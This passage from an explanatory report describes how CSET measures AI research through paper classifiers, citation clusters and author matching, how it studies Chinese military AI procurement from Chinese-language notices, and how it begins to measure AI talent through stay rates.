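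CSET uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier learns which wording in titles and abstracts goes with the AI categories, and CSET then runs it on papers from other sources. CSET can retrain the classifier on newer papers as arXiv's authors change what they call AI.

Precision and recall measure how well the classifier works. Precision is the share of papers labeled as AI that really are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI papers that the classifier finds. A classifier that labels only the most obvious papers as AI will have high precision but low recall, while one that labels every paper as AI will have perfect recall but very low precision.

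James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Murdick described the first version in 2020. It used SciBERT, a language model trained on 1.14 million scientific papers. Schoeberl and colleagues give that version's precision as 83 percent and its recall as 85 percent. By 2023 CSET had replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, a similar model also trained on the citations between papers. Precision rose to 89 percent and recall to 87 percent.

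CSET tested the newer classifier on 234,353 arXiv papers, of which 37,136 had AI labels. At the measured error rates, it would find about 32,300 of the AI papers, miss about 4,800 and wrongly label about 4,000 others as AI. These errors nearly cancel, giving a total of about 36,300, so a count of AI papers can be close to right even though about one in nine of the papers labeled as AI is mislabeled. A comparison between countries also requires the errors to fall evenly on each country's papers, and a test on arXiv cannot show whether they do in papers published elsewhere.

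Most of the improvement since 2019 probably came from more examples, because the number of arXiv papers with AI labels had grown by 130 percent. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained SciBERT and SPECTER on the same sample and found almost the same precision and recall, though SPECTER trains faster.

CSET also tried training SPECTER on topic labels that OpenAlex's software had assigned automatically. That version classified 93 percent of all papers correctly but found only 60 percent of those about AI. Most papers aren't about AI, so a classifier can get most labels right while missing many of the AI papers an analyst needs. CSET therefore reports precision and recall as well as overall accuracy.

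In a harder test, Schoeberl and colleagues found that the classifier recognized 81 percent of papers from 13 leading AI conferences. A search for 139 English and Chinese keywords, which CSET staff had compiled by hand, found only half of them. The 81 percent may be slightly too low, because some of the papers the classifier missed were not really about AI. One was a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace.

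The choice of method affects China's apparent share of AI papers much more than America's. Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to 72 million publications: keywords, automatic subject fields, the classifier and research clusters. With each method, 13 or 14 percent of the AI papers had an author at an American institution. The Chinese share was 35 percent with clusters, 38 percent with the classifier, 41 percent with subject fields and 44 percent with keywords. Five million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four.

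Part of the Chinese variation arises because the classifier works only on English titles and abstracts, while the keyword search included 35 Chinese terms. Schoeberl and colleagues recommended using the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese, although they had not tested how accurate the Chinese keywords were.

CSET still uses SPECTER models trained on arXiv labels, according to ETO. Separate models identify papers on computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity. CSET includes the vision, language and robotics papers in its AI total even if the main model missed them. Another classifier identifies AI safety papers.

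CSET uses a generative language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to identify papers on large language models and computer chips. The model first summarizes a paper's purpose, problem and methods in one sentence, then classifies the summary as describing work on language models, chips or neither. In tests on papers that CSET staff had labeled, Aiken and colleagues found 88 percent precision and 100 percent recall for language models, and 86 percent precision and 73 percent recall for chips. CSET's count of almost 1.2 million chip papers may therefore have missed more than a quarter of the relevant research.

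### Research clusters and the Map of Science

A classifier can find papers only on subjects that someone has already named. CSET also groups papers into research clusters, which may bring together work on a new problem before researchers have agreed on a name for it. ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters describes nearly 92,000 of them. The Map of Science, a free online tool, shows each cluster as a point and usually places closely connected clusters near one another.

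CSET built its clusters of papers from citations alone until December 2025, when it began to combine citations with text similarity. A multilingual language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two papers can therefore be connected even if neither cites the other.

The software then applies the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with high modularity, meaning many links inside them and few to other groups. The algorithm starts from random choices, so it can put the same paper in different groups each time. CSET therefore ran it five times and kept a citation link only if the two papers landed in the same group in at least three runs.

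CSET runs the algorithm again on the remaining papers and links. It breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves each paper to the cluster with which it has the strongest connection. It assigns papers the same way if it left them out earlier for having too few citations or being too recent. On average, fewer than 1 percent of papers change clusters when CSET repeats the process.

The Map rates each cluster's growth over the past three years as a percentile, so a cluster rated 90 grew faster than 90 percent of the others. Half the clusters will therefore always rate below 50, even when all of science is expanding.

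A separate model forecasts "extreme growth", which CSET defines as at least 8 percent a year for the next three years, or about 26 percent in total. It uses four kinds of information:

- how recent the cluster's papers are
- how recent the citations to them are
- how many of the papers appeared in leading journals and conferences
- how fast the cluster has grown compared with all research

The forecast is yes or no, and about 5 percent of clusters get a yes. CSET makes no forecast for clusters with fewer than 20 papers from the past year, which excludes the smallest new fields.

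A stable cluster is not necessarily meaningful. Researchers may cite one another because they work on the same problem, or because they know one another or write in the same language. ETO warns that some clusters have no obvious theme. Aiken and colleagues note that clusters don't match topics neatly and vary in how well they work for literature searches. An official who wants everything on one subject may have to look through several clusters that also include other work.

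The number of clusters also depends on CSET's data and settings. Schoeberl and colleagues counted more than 120,000 in July 2023. After CSET updated the Map that December, CSET (2023) reported just over 85,000.

### Matching authors to organizations and countries

Authors may list the same employer as "Google", "Google UK" or "AI Team - Google Research". Entity resolution means deciding which names refer to the same organization. Without it, a ranking would split Google's papers among many apparent employers and place each of them too low.

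CSET uses its own software to standardize the organization names that authors wrote, although the databases it uses often supply cleaned-up versions. Where it can, the software links each standard name to the Research Organization Registry, a public list that gives each research organization an identifier and a country. If an organization is not on the list, the software estimates its country from the available text. It finds no country for 28 percent of the distinct organizations in the corpus.

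CSET assigns each paper to the authors' employers at the time. If a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, the earlier papers still count toward the totals for Georgetown and the United States. National totals therefore show where people worked, so a Chinese citizen at an American university adds to the American total. Territories with their own international country code, such as Hong Kong, may appear separately from the state they belong to.

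CSET updated its entity resolution model in October 2025. That fall, Toner said of the work in ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the data team "blew past previous results" by using language models in a "carefully designed and validated pipeline". She gave no measurements, so it's unclear how large the gain was or whether it was the same for Chinese and American names.

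OpenAlex runs its own matching software, and its *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98 percent and recall above 90 percent for most academic institutions. Across its more than 500 million works, that still means millions of errors. Companies and small institutes are harder to match because they publish less and often have short names made of common words, such as Optical Sciences. CSET often studies companies, so an average dominated by universities could make its results look more reliable than they are.

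Toner's example was that "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google. "Google London" is another way of writing the company's name, but DeepMind is a laboratory that Google owns. According to ETO, the merged corpus still does not group subsidiaries under their parent company, so an analyst who ranks companies by their research has to add those connections separately.

Such grouping is manageable on a smaller scale. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), a study from outside CSET, covered nearly 74,000 papers on computational linguistics, while CSET's merged corpus has more than 3,000 times as many. The study used a language model to extract employers from the papers, which produced 50,076 different names. It then used the registry and a written list of aliases to reduce them to 18,108 institutions, with DeepMind assigned to Google.

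### How counting rules change a country's share

Even if every record were correct, an analyst would have to decide how to count papers by authors from more than one country. Whole counting gives each country full credit for any paper with at least one author from that country. Fractional counting divides one credit among the countries, for example in proportion to their numbers of authors.

In this invented example, researchers publish 100 AI papers in a year. Forty have authors only from Country A, 30 have authors only from Country B, and 10 have authors only from other countries. The remaining 20 each have one author from A and three from B.

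With whole counting, country A gets 40 + 20 = 60 papers and country B gets 30 + 20 = 50. The shares of A, B and the rest add up to 120 percent because the joint papers count twice. With fractional counting, A gets a quarter of each joint paper and B gets three quarters. A's total is then 40 + 5 = 45 and B's is 30 + 15 = 45, so A no longer leads.

Suppose that, of the ten most cited papers, A's authors wrote two alone, B's authors wrote three alone, and the other five were joint. Whole counting gives A seven papers and B eight. Fractional counting gives A 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 and B 3 + 3.75 = 6.75.

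| Invented example | All 100 papers | Ten most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, whole counting | 60% | 70% |
| Country B, whole counting | 50% | 80% |
| Country A, fractional counting | 45% | 32.5% |
| Country B, fractional counting | 45% | 67.5% |

Under whole counting, Country A's share of the most cited papers is higher than its share of all papers, but under fractional counting it is lower. This is because half of the most cited papers are joint, and A supplied only one in four of the authors on each joint paper. Depending on the measure, a newspaper could truthfully report that A leads, that the countries are level or that B is far ahead.

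Whole counting suits measuring how much research a country takes part in. Fractional counting better estimates how much of the work its researchers did, although it assumes that all co-authors contributed equally. The Map of Science uses whole counting, so the American share of a cluster is the percentage of its papers from the past five years with at least one author at an American organization. A paper with one American author and nineteen Chinese authors adds as much to the American figure as to the Chinese one.

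### The public tools and Project ATLAS

The Map of Science went online in October 2021 and is now part of ETO. The platform's other tools use the same corpus. The Research Almanac shows who publishes on each emerging subject, the Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research, and PARAT covers AI work at private companies. A congressional aide can look up a figure in these tools without asking CSET for a study.

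The merged corpus is not public because it includes licensed commercial data. CSET releases many of its labels in a form that anyone can attach to OpenAlex's free records, most recently in a dataset published in May (CSET, 2026). Outsiders can use the dataset to check whether CSET labeled a particular paper as AI, but they can't reproduce a count that depends on the complete corpus.

Papers alone show little about whether anyone has used a discovery. In 2026, CSET launched Project ATLAS to connect papers more closely with patents. Google.org gave CSET $2 million for the work.

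ATLAS builds on CSET's existing links between papers and patents. The Lens records which papers a patent cites, and the Map of Science shows how many patents from the past ten years cite the papers in each cluster. CSET has also used The Lens and another patent database, PATSTAT, to group patents into clusters of their own, as ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset explains. An analyst could use these links to see, for example, that companies have begun to patent products based on battery chemistry that academics have studied for years.

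CSET plans to build a Map of Patents, improve its Map of Science and expand its Research Almanac, according to the web page for its Project Atlas. The data team also plans to test language models for summarizing papers and patents and for predicting growth, and to develop new measures of how people apply science. Some of this work has begun. Since April 2026, the Map of Science has shown a title and a one-sentence summary for each cluster, both written by a Google language model. CSET uses a second prompt to check the wording, and its staff check a sample for invented content.

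The method for linking papers with patents is still under discussion. On May 28, 2026, CSET brought together 16 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits to suggest new ways to link the two and present the links. CSET's *Creating ATLAS*, published that September, summarizes their ideas. One difficulty is that a citation in a patent is only indirect evidence of use, since the inventor may have built on the paper or mentioned it only as background.

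Google has an interest in the results because its own research and patents are in the data. This isn't evidence that Google influenced the project, and open datasets would make any bias easier to find. Bias would be easier still to find if CSET published how accurately its new methods identify work by Google and its competitors.

### Can one researcher now do the same work?

In the 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, told Toner that he could now program data visualizations in two hours, work he used to assume required a team and budget like CSET's. He asked what this meant for the center.

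Toner replied that CSET was looking at the matter "from the opposite side", by asking what a larger team could do that an individual still couldn't. Her examples were entity resolution and the study of Chinese military contracts. She said a team could also check its results and compare models to learn when a task needs an expensive one and when a cheaper, faster one is good enough for large volumes.

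CSET's own experiments support part of Schneider's case. Toney-Wails and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of papers and asked whether each paper was about AI. With a good prompt, both models matched arXiv's labels 94 percent of the time, against 96 percent for the trained classifier. In their work on language models and chips, Aiken and colleagues needed far fewer hand-labeled papers than an ordinary classifier would have required. Labeling used to be one of the main reasons to have a team, and these models made it much less work.

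In the same study, Toney-Wails and colleagues trained a new classifier on papers that GPT had labeled. It scored 82 percent on papers from 13 leading conferences, nine points more than a classifier trained on arXiv's labels. But Schoeberl and colleagues had already reported 81 percent for CSET's regular arXiv classifier on papers from the same conferences, so the gain over the classifier CSET was actually using may have been only about one point.

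A person working alone can do such checks, but needs time and a set of correct answers to test against. CSET has built up such sets since 2019. It also pays for licensed data and repairs its software when a database changes its format. These are better reasons to have a team than programming skill, which is becoming easier to obtain. An individual with a narrow question can often start from CSET's free labels and do the rest with a language model. CSET's advantage is greatest for questions that cover many fields and countries, or that someone will need to ask again every year.

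### Where the method fails

The most serious known gap concerns China. ETO warns that many Chinese papers appear only in Chinese journals that its sources don't cover. Earlier versions of the corpus included more of these papers, but CSET and many other organizations outside China have lost access. As a result, Japanese is now the second most common language for titles, after English, at 5 percent, although China produces much more research than Japan.

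This problem affects counts of all papers most. Chinese scientists often publish their most ambitious work in English, so a count of highly cited papers should be less affected. It will still be somewhat affected, because the missing journals also contain citations. If 30 Chinese articles cite a paper and the corpus has only ten of them, the paper will look less influential than it is.

Citations have other weaknesses as a measure of quality. Scientists in some fields cite many more papers than those in others. CSET's basic citation percentile compares a paper with all others from the same year, whatever their subject, and the Map averages these percentiles to rate a cluster. A good cluster in mathematics may therefore rate below an ordinary one in medicine. For the most important papers in each cluster, CSET also gives a percentile within the field, which is a fairer comparison. Neither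 figure shows whether other researchers cited a paper to use it or to criticize it.

Publication delay matters most for AI because the field changes quickly. ETO's rule of thumb is that records for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete. An apparent fall in a country's output at the end of a chart may therefore reflect only papers that have not yet been added to the databases.

The clusters lag even further behind, because ETO says a paper can help define them only if it is more than 1,000 days old. CSET last recalculated the clusters in 2025. If it applied the rule as written, almost nothing published after early 2023 affected their boundaries, which leaves out nearly all the research that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. CSET adds newer papers to the existing clusters about once a month. The Map can therefore show that an established subject is growing again,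 but papers on a new subject may remain scattered among older clusters until the next recalculation.

None of these methods can cover unpublished research, and ETO says it has "no way of knowing" how much exists. This is a large gap for AI, because companies build many of the most advanced systems and have commercial reasons to keep their best techniques secret. If a company stops publishing its most important results, its share of papers will fall even as its systems improve.

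The public record also makes companies look less active than they are. CSET takes an organization's type from the research registry and leaves it blank for organizations not listed there, so a new company may publish openly and still not be counted as industry. To compare the leading AI developers, analysts also need other evidence, such as tests of their models, the people they hire and the chips they buy.

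## How CSET studies China from Chinese-language sources

Some of the evidence missing from research papers is public in China, but only in Chinese. The military announces many of its purchases, companies describe their products and customers on their websites, and local governments publish plans for new industries. CSET's analysts find such documents, work out who issued them and translate the important ones. If they find enough documents of one kind, they also sort them into a dataset.

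CSET's largest use of this method has been to study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to CSET, most analyses of military AI had focused on what states hoped to have. Purchase notices are better evidence of what a military is buying now.

### The open-source tradition

Hannas brought this kind of work to CSET from the CIA. According to CSET's staff profile, *William Hannas*, he began his career serving on submarines and breaking foreign ciphers, and is now the center's lead analyst.

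CSET argues that American intelligence agencies rely too little on open sources. It says the United States uses open-source work to support secret reporting, while China turns to open sources first. In CSET's *Open Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis*, Hannas and his colleagues called for a national center to monitor foreign science and technology. They wrote that China employs more than 60,000 people to do this and that the United States has no equivalent. They also noted that the American share of the world's research and development had fallen from over two-thirds in 1960 to under one-third, so most new work now happens abroad.

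Hannas told House lawmakers in 2023 that American monitoring of foreign science was "frankly pathetic", The Washington Times (2023) reported. He thought it was worse than useless because it gave the impression that someone was keeping watch. He has an interest in making this argument, since CSET does the kind of work he wants the government to do more of. The figure of 60,000 also measures how many people China employs rather than how much they find out.

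### Finding documents and judging their authors

An analyst first has to establish who issued a document. Chinese military units often sign purchase notices with a number instead of a name, so a notice may show what was bought but not what kind of organization wanted it. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021), a study of the PLA's AI purchases, identifies Unit 63796 as probably the Xichang Space Launch Center.

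Newspapers need similar care. The *21st Century Business Herald*, which looks like an ordinary business daily, belongs to a media group that the Communist Party's Guangdong committee controls, according to a note by CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, in his *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*. The paper's business news may still be accurate, but its editorials on industrial policy have a different standing from a private consultant's opinion.

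Even a text by an official may not state policy. CSIS, a Washington think tank with its own translation project, considers whether each document gives the official line or makes a new argument that might influence it, and whether it is a signal to audiences at home or abroad. In 2021, three PLA researchers wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and threatened international law. Other Chinese officers and engineers think that people will be too slow to respond to attacks without fully automated systems. Fedasiuk and his co-authors treated these as competing opinions. They then examined military laboratories' research and concluded that the PLA might yet develop weapons that find and attack people on their own.

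Official English translations are a poor substitute for the Chinese text. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* reports critical differences between passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, and the government's own translations. The versions differed in how they presented China's view of the world, its goals and its means of achieving them. The foreign ministry chooses its translators from top universities through a strict process, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain all the differences.

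### The translation program

Murphy spent 14 years at the CIA in jobs including linguist, analyst and editor before joining CSET. CSET's staff profile, *Ben Murphy*, lists him on the data science team. His program translates mainly from Chinese, though it also published translations of a set of Russian AI policies in December 2022. CSET publishes the translations in a free catalog and introduces groups of them in short posts. Anyone can request a translation through a form on its website, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on Chinese recruitment of foreign experts.

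The catalog contains laws, budgets, official notices and articles. In 2020 the translators published a draft of China's export control law while the country's parliament was still considering it. They also translated a 2018 article by a Chinese state think tank about military-civil fusion, the policy of joining China's civilian and defense industries. The policy worried some American officials, but CSET says the article's author praised the United States as a model for it and thought China could learn from American legislation.

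In 2018 the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on imports, and CSET published the first English version in May 2022. CSET's researchers also used Chinese-language sources for reports on guidance funds, through which the Chinese government puts public and private money into technologies such as AI.

Murphy's glossary gives a preferred English translation for each Chinese term, with alternatives and the date of the last change. He marks some translations as tentative. For instance, he translates 智脑, an AI model from the internet company 360, as "Smart Brain" because the company's website gives no English name, and he notes that some newspapers do the same. Consistent names help the data team as well as readers, because an analyst could count a laboratory twice if two translators gave it different English names.

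### What the Chinese military bought in 2020

A research analyst (Ryan Fedasiuk), a software engineer (Jennifer Melot) and a translator (Murphy) wrote *Harnessed Lightning*. They began with 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Many were inquiries or requests for bids. The team used the 18,354 public notices that announced the winner of an equipment contract, because an award is stronger evidence that the buyer received something. These contracts covered goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

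CSET's researchers searched the names of the contracts for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 matches. They then read the matches and removed 180. The word 学习 ("learning"), for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

The share was 5 percent among the five main service branches, and only about 1 percent among the state companies, research institutes and other bodies that awarded the rest. The authors sorted the 343 contracts by use:

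| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | targets in the form of a drone swarm |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | processing of texts in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | automatic test equipment for satellites |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | software for grouping opinions on the internet |
| Simulation and training | 22 | a simulation service for a naval aviation university |
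| Command and control | 15 | a decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | automatic detection of targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | testing of an accelerator card for computers |

To check this sorting, the authors used Elicit, an AI research assistant, which learned from their labels for some of the contracts and then labeled the others. Its labels matched theirs in only 50 percent of cases. One author reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, which raised the match to 62 percent. The authors kept their own labels for the remaining disagreements.

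This was a weak check. Language models were much less capable in 2021, so Elicit may have made most of the mistakes, but the paper does not report how often two people agreed when they labeled the contracts separately. Some categories also overlap, so software that helps an unmanned boat recognize targets could belong under vehicles or target recognition. The order of the largest categories is probably right, but the one-contract difference between command and target recognition is too small to be meaningful.

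Of the 273 suppliers named in the notices, 166, or 61 percent, were private companies. (The paper says in one place that these companies won 61 percent of the contracts, but the figure is their share of suppliers.) About two-thirds of the private companies had opened since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees. No supplier won more than four contracts. Only 8 percent of the suppliers were on the American government's lists of restricted Chinese organizations.

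The estimate of spending is much less reliable. The 205 contracts with a stated price totaled about $49 million, and the largest was worth $3 million, but the authors estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is 1.9 percent of its equipment budget of about $86 billion, and the estimate assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of public contracts. The two shares could differ greatly, because a contract for a warship counts the same as one for a box of ball bearings.

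If the contracts without a listed price were worth as much on average as the others, all 343 would total about $82 million over eight months, or a little over $120 million a year. The $1.6 billion estimate is 13 times as high. Fedasiuk and his colleagues had reasons to think the public records understated spending, because the PLA keeps its most expensive projects secret and spends much of its AI money on research. But they called their estimate a minimum, and the records support a minimum of only $49 million.

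They also concluded that China's military spent about as much on AI as America's. They cited estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Their Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion included drones, so it should be compared with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, and most of the Chinese range is below that. A later CSET report compared the two militaries' purchases from April to November 2020 using the same seven categories, which is a better method than comparing budget estimates.

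The authors expected the PLA to use AI over the next five to ten years to weaken the American advantage under the sea and to jam American information systems. Only five of the 343 contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, so the undersea forecast depends more on the research papers and reports of sea trials that they also cited. They wrote in their conclusion that information and electronic warfare accounted for a plurality of contracts, but they had counted only 29 in that category and 121 for vehicles.

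According to *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, CSET released the 343 notices so that others could check its work. Outsiders can look through them for contracts that have little to do with AI, but they can't find AI contracts that the 14 search terms missed, because the release leaves out the other 18,000 public awards.

### Who won contracts in 2023 and 2024

Four years later, CSET had many more notices and used a language model to read them. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA had published between January 2023 and December 2024. They chose them in four steps:

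1. They searched for notices containing any of a long list of Chinese terms, from "neural network" to "swarm".
2. They compared the project titles with two more lists. One contained words that suggest AI, and the other contained words that suggest something else, such as "hospital" or "canteen".
3. They had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each notice against a written definition of an AI-related purchase.
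4. They accepted the result if the word lists and the model agreed. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

The definition was broad. It left out medical systems but included any hardware that might use AI, as well as collecting, processing or labeling data. The list of words suggesting AI included 数据 ("data"), 软件 ("software") and 实验 ("experiment"), which appear in the titles of many ordinary projects. For these titles, the result in effect depended on the model, and nobody had to review a title that the model also classified as AI-related.

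The two lists could also conflict. A military electronics institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract whose title contains both 大数据 ("big data"), which suggests AI, and 建设 ("construction"), which suggests something else. The authors counted the contract but did not explain which list took priority.

The same model extracted the price, winner and bidders from each notice. The authors checked a sample by hand and described the results as accurate, but gave no error rate. This fell short of the center's usual practice, since its data team publishes error rates for the classifiers it uses on research papers.

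The authors then used company websites and business registers to look up every organization that had won at least two contracts. They credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, which reduced 439 names to 338 organizations. They called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it did not describe itself as state-owned.

| Type of organization | Number | Total of stated prices | Average stated price |
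|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received 63 percent of the money. The most frequent winners were established suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech technology company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

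A nontraditional vendor may still have close ties to the state. Two regional governments invested heavily in Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker whose founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state institute. The company sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues called this one of the first known cases of a company that was not state-owned supplying a complete military system. The sale is good evidence that the PLA buys from new companies, but much weaker evidence that those companies are independent of the government.

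The 61 percent of suppliers in the 2021 study and the 72 percent in the 2025 study aren't comparable, so they don't show that private companies' role grew. The 2021 study counted every named supplier and looked for signs of majority state ownership. The 2025 study classified only organizations with at least two contracts and relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

McFaul and his co-authors found that all three groups won 61 to 63 percent of the contracts they were known to have bid for. They thought this challenged the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. But the comparison included only organizations that had won at least twice. A small company that bid 20 times and won once would have been left out, so the figures don't measure how hard it is for newcomers to win. Most notices also listed only the top three bids.

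The findings about universities are more useful in practice. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their links to the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts, it rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not cover another eight. East China Normal University, which the tracker rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A foreign university that relied only on the tracker to check a possible partner would have missed these contracts.

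The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of 20 percent, although the report gives it as 16 percent. The authors couldn't compare full years because they were missing a set of notices from January to April 2023. The PLA may have been buying more AI, but it may also have published a larger share of its contracts.

### What the notices leave out

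Requests for bids explain what a product should do in more detail than award notices, which usually just name it. For the follow-up, *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in early 2026, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied thousands of public requests from the same two years. They selected requests related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They found that the PLA wanted AI in every domain of warfare, including software to help commanders make decisions, to improve sensors and to combine data from different sources.

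The PLA was also seeking systems to follow foreign news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Many requests allowed little time for development, which the researchers took as a sign that the PLA was experimenting cheaply with existing technology instead of waiting for breakthroughs.

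A request is evidence of what the PLA wants, but suppliers may be unable to provide it. The PLA also seems to hide its requests more often than its purchases. In the 2020 records, 12 percent of award notices were confidential or secret, compared with 30 percent of requests for bids and 52 percent of notices of requirements, which state a need at an earlier stage. If that pattern continued, the study of requests had a larger gap in its data than the study of awards. The most sensitive programs may not have appeared in the records at all.

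None of the three studies could establish from the notices whether a product worked. Fedasiuk and his colleagues wrote only that the PLA had "ostensibly received" what it bought. A supplier might deliver late, fail a test or sell a system that soldiers never use. The word "intelligent" in a title is weak evidence that a product uses machine learning, because Chinese companies and officials apply it to many kinds of equipment. The authors admitted that for most of the vehicles in their study, they did not know whether the vehicle used machine learning.

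The notices for command systems were especially vague, so the authors used advertisements from companies that claimed the PLA as a client. StarSee, for example, advertised software to identify foreign weapons in images and estimate the threat they posed. The authors could not confirm that the PLA had bought every product they described from these advertisements, and companies have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

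### Sources that close

Chinese sources have become harder to reach from abroad. CSET has lost many of the Chinese journals in its collection of research papers. The China Open Source Observatory, a project that translates Chinese documents and teaches people to read them, says it is now harder to learn what China's leaders think and plan. It still considers open-source analysis possible if people can find the documents and know how to read them.

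The procurement studies depend on what the PLA chooses to publish. If it closed its notices to foreigners, the work would stop, but the reason would be obvious. A partial change could do more damage because it might go unnoticed. If units stopped announcing purchases of target recognition systems but still announced those of office software and training simulators, the number of notices might hardly change, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the PLA had lost interest in target recognition.

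Analysts can watch for this by counting notices by month, buyer and product type. These counts make a sudden gap easy to see, such as the one in early 2023, although McFaul and his colleagues did not say what caused it. The 2020 records offered a better safeguard because they included the names of confidential and secret notices, so researchers could tell how much they were unable to read.

Many of the Chinese company pages cited in the 2025 study are linked through Perma.cc, which stores copies of web pages, so readers can still check them if the company deletes the original. Saved copies do not help with notices that have not yet been published.

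CSET's openness may make the problem worse. When it publishes the names of military units and suppliers along with the original notices, it shows Chinese officials what foreigners can learn from those notices. It could publish less, but then outsiders would have no way to find its mistakes.

### What a trained reader adds

Machine translation has made it much easier to get the gist of a Chinese document. CSET's tool Scout provides English summaries of Chinese articles on science and technology. *Introducing Scout*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that users can open the original or a machine translation with one click. ETO advises users not to cite the summaries in published work because they may contain translation or summarization errors.

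CSET staffed its two studies of contract awards differently. Murphy co-authored the 2021 study. The third author of the 2025 study was a data scientist, Daniel Chou, and the team thanked Murphy for feedback and help with translation. They searched with Chinese terms and had the model judge the notices, so nobody had to translate all 2,857 before counting them. Translators were still useful for titles and quotations shown to English readers.

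Single words can still mislead. The term 集群 (*jiqun*) means a swarm in the title of a contract that Harbin Engineering University won for underwater vehicles. In Murphy's glossary, it appears in the names of regional plans for industrial clusters. In 集群通信, it refers to trunked radio, a system that lets many users share a few channels. McFaul and his colleagues translated that phrase literally, as "cluster communication", but knew it was not about AI and put it on the list of words for rejecting notices. Someone who searched English translations for "swarm" could miss the underwater vehicles or pick up the radios, depending on how the software had translated 集群.

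*Harnessed Lightning* probably contains a more serious misreading. Its short list of AI contracts for electronic warfare includes one in which Unit 63796, the probable launch center, bought an "autonomous and controllable transformation" of its software management system. The English looks like a literal translation of 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), a set phrase in Chinese technology policy for technology that China controls itself, without depending on foreign suppliers. If that was the original wording, the unit was replacing foreign software with Chinese software, which has nothing to do with autonomous machines or electronic warfare.

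This could happen because one of the 14 search terms was 自主, which means "autonomous" when it describes a drone but "independent" or "homegrown" in this phrase. The 343 contracts may therefore include others of the same kind. Having an expert on the team was not enough to prevent the mistake, since Murphy, a professional translator, co-wrote the paper. To catch it, someone who knew the phrase had to look at that title and ask why a launch center would want autonomous software management.

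A current language model would probably recognize the phrase if given the whole notice, and CSET's newer method might have caught the mistake. But people still write the definition that the model applies and choose the search terms that determine which notices it processes. Someone who knows that 自主 has two meanings can explain this in the model's instructions or check a sample of the notices that contain the term. CSET's released data includes the contract titles, so a Chinese speaker could still count how many of the 343 use the phrase.

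## How CSET measures the movement of AI talent

CSET counts people as well as papers and contracts. Analysts can use degree records, surveys, online profiles and job advertisements to work out where AI researchers trained and who later hired them. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a July 2019 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner said that CSET's data team was gathering résumés and job postings from open sources (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

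Studying talent also suited the founders' views on policy. Toner had just testified to a congressional commission on China and warned its members not to treat AI like a rocket or an aircraft that the United States could keep inside its borders. She said AI researchers shared almost all their discoveries online, and restrictions would drive the best researchers abroad. A government can still compete for researchers even if it can't keep their ideas within its borders.

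The podcast's summary described immigration as the main policy area that AI should affect, but Toner's answer was narrower. When Wiblin asked whether changing the law to admit AI scientists was "the no-brainer", she agreed, "if you ignore political considerations". She had heard that any immigration bill in Congress would turn into a fight over the whole system, so CSET was looking for changes agencies could make on their own. That September, Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) published the center's preliminary assessment, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*.

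### How a stay rate works

The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates still living in the country where they studied after a given number of years:

Stay rate = (foreign graduates still in the country ÷ all foreign graduates in the group) × 100

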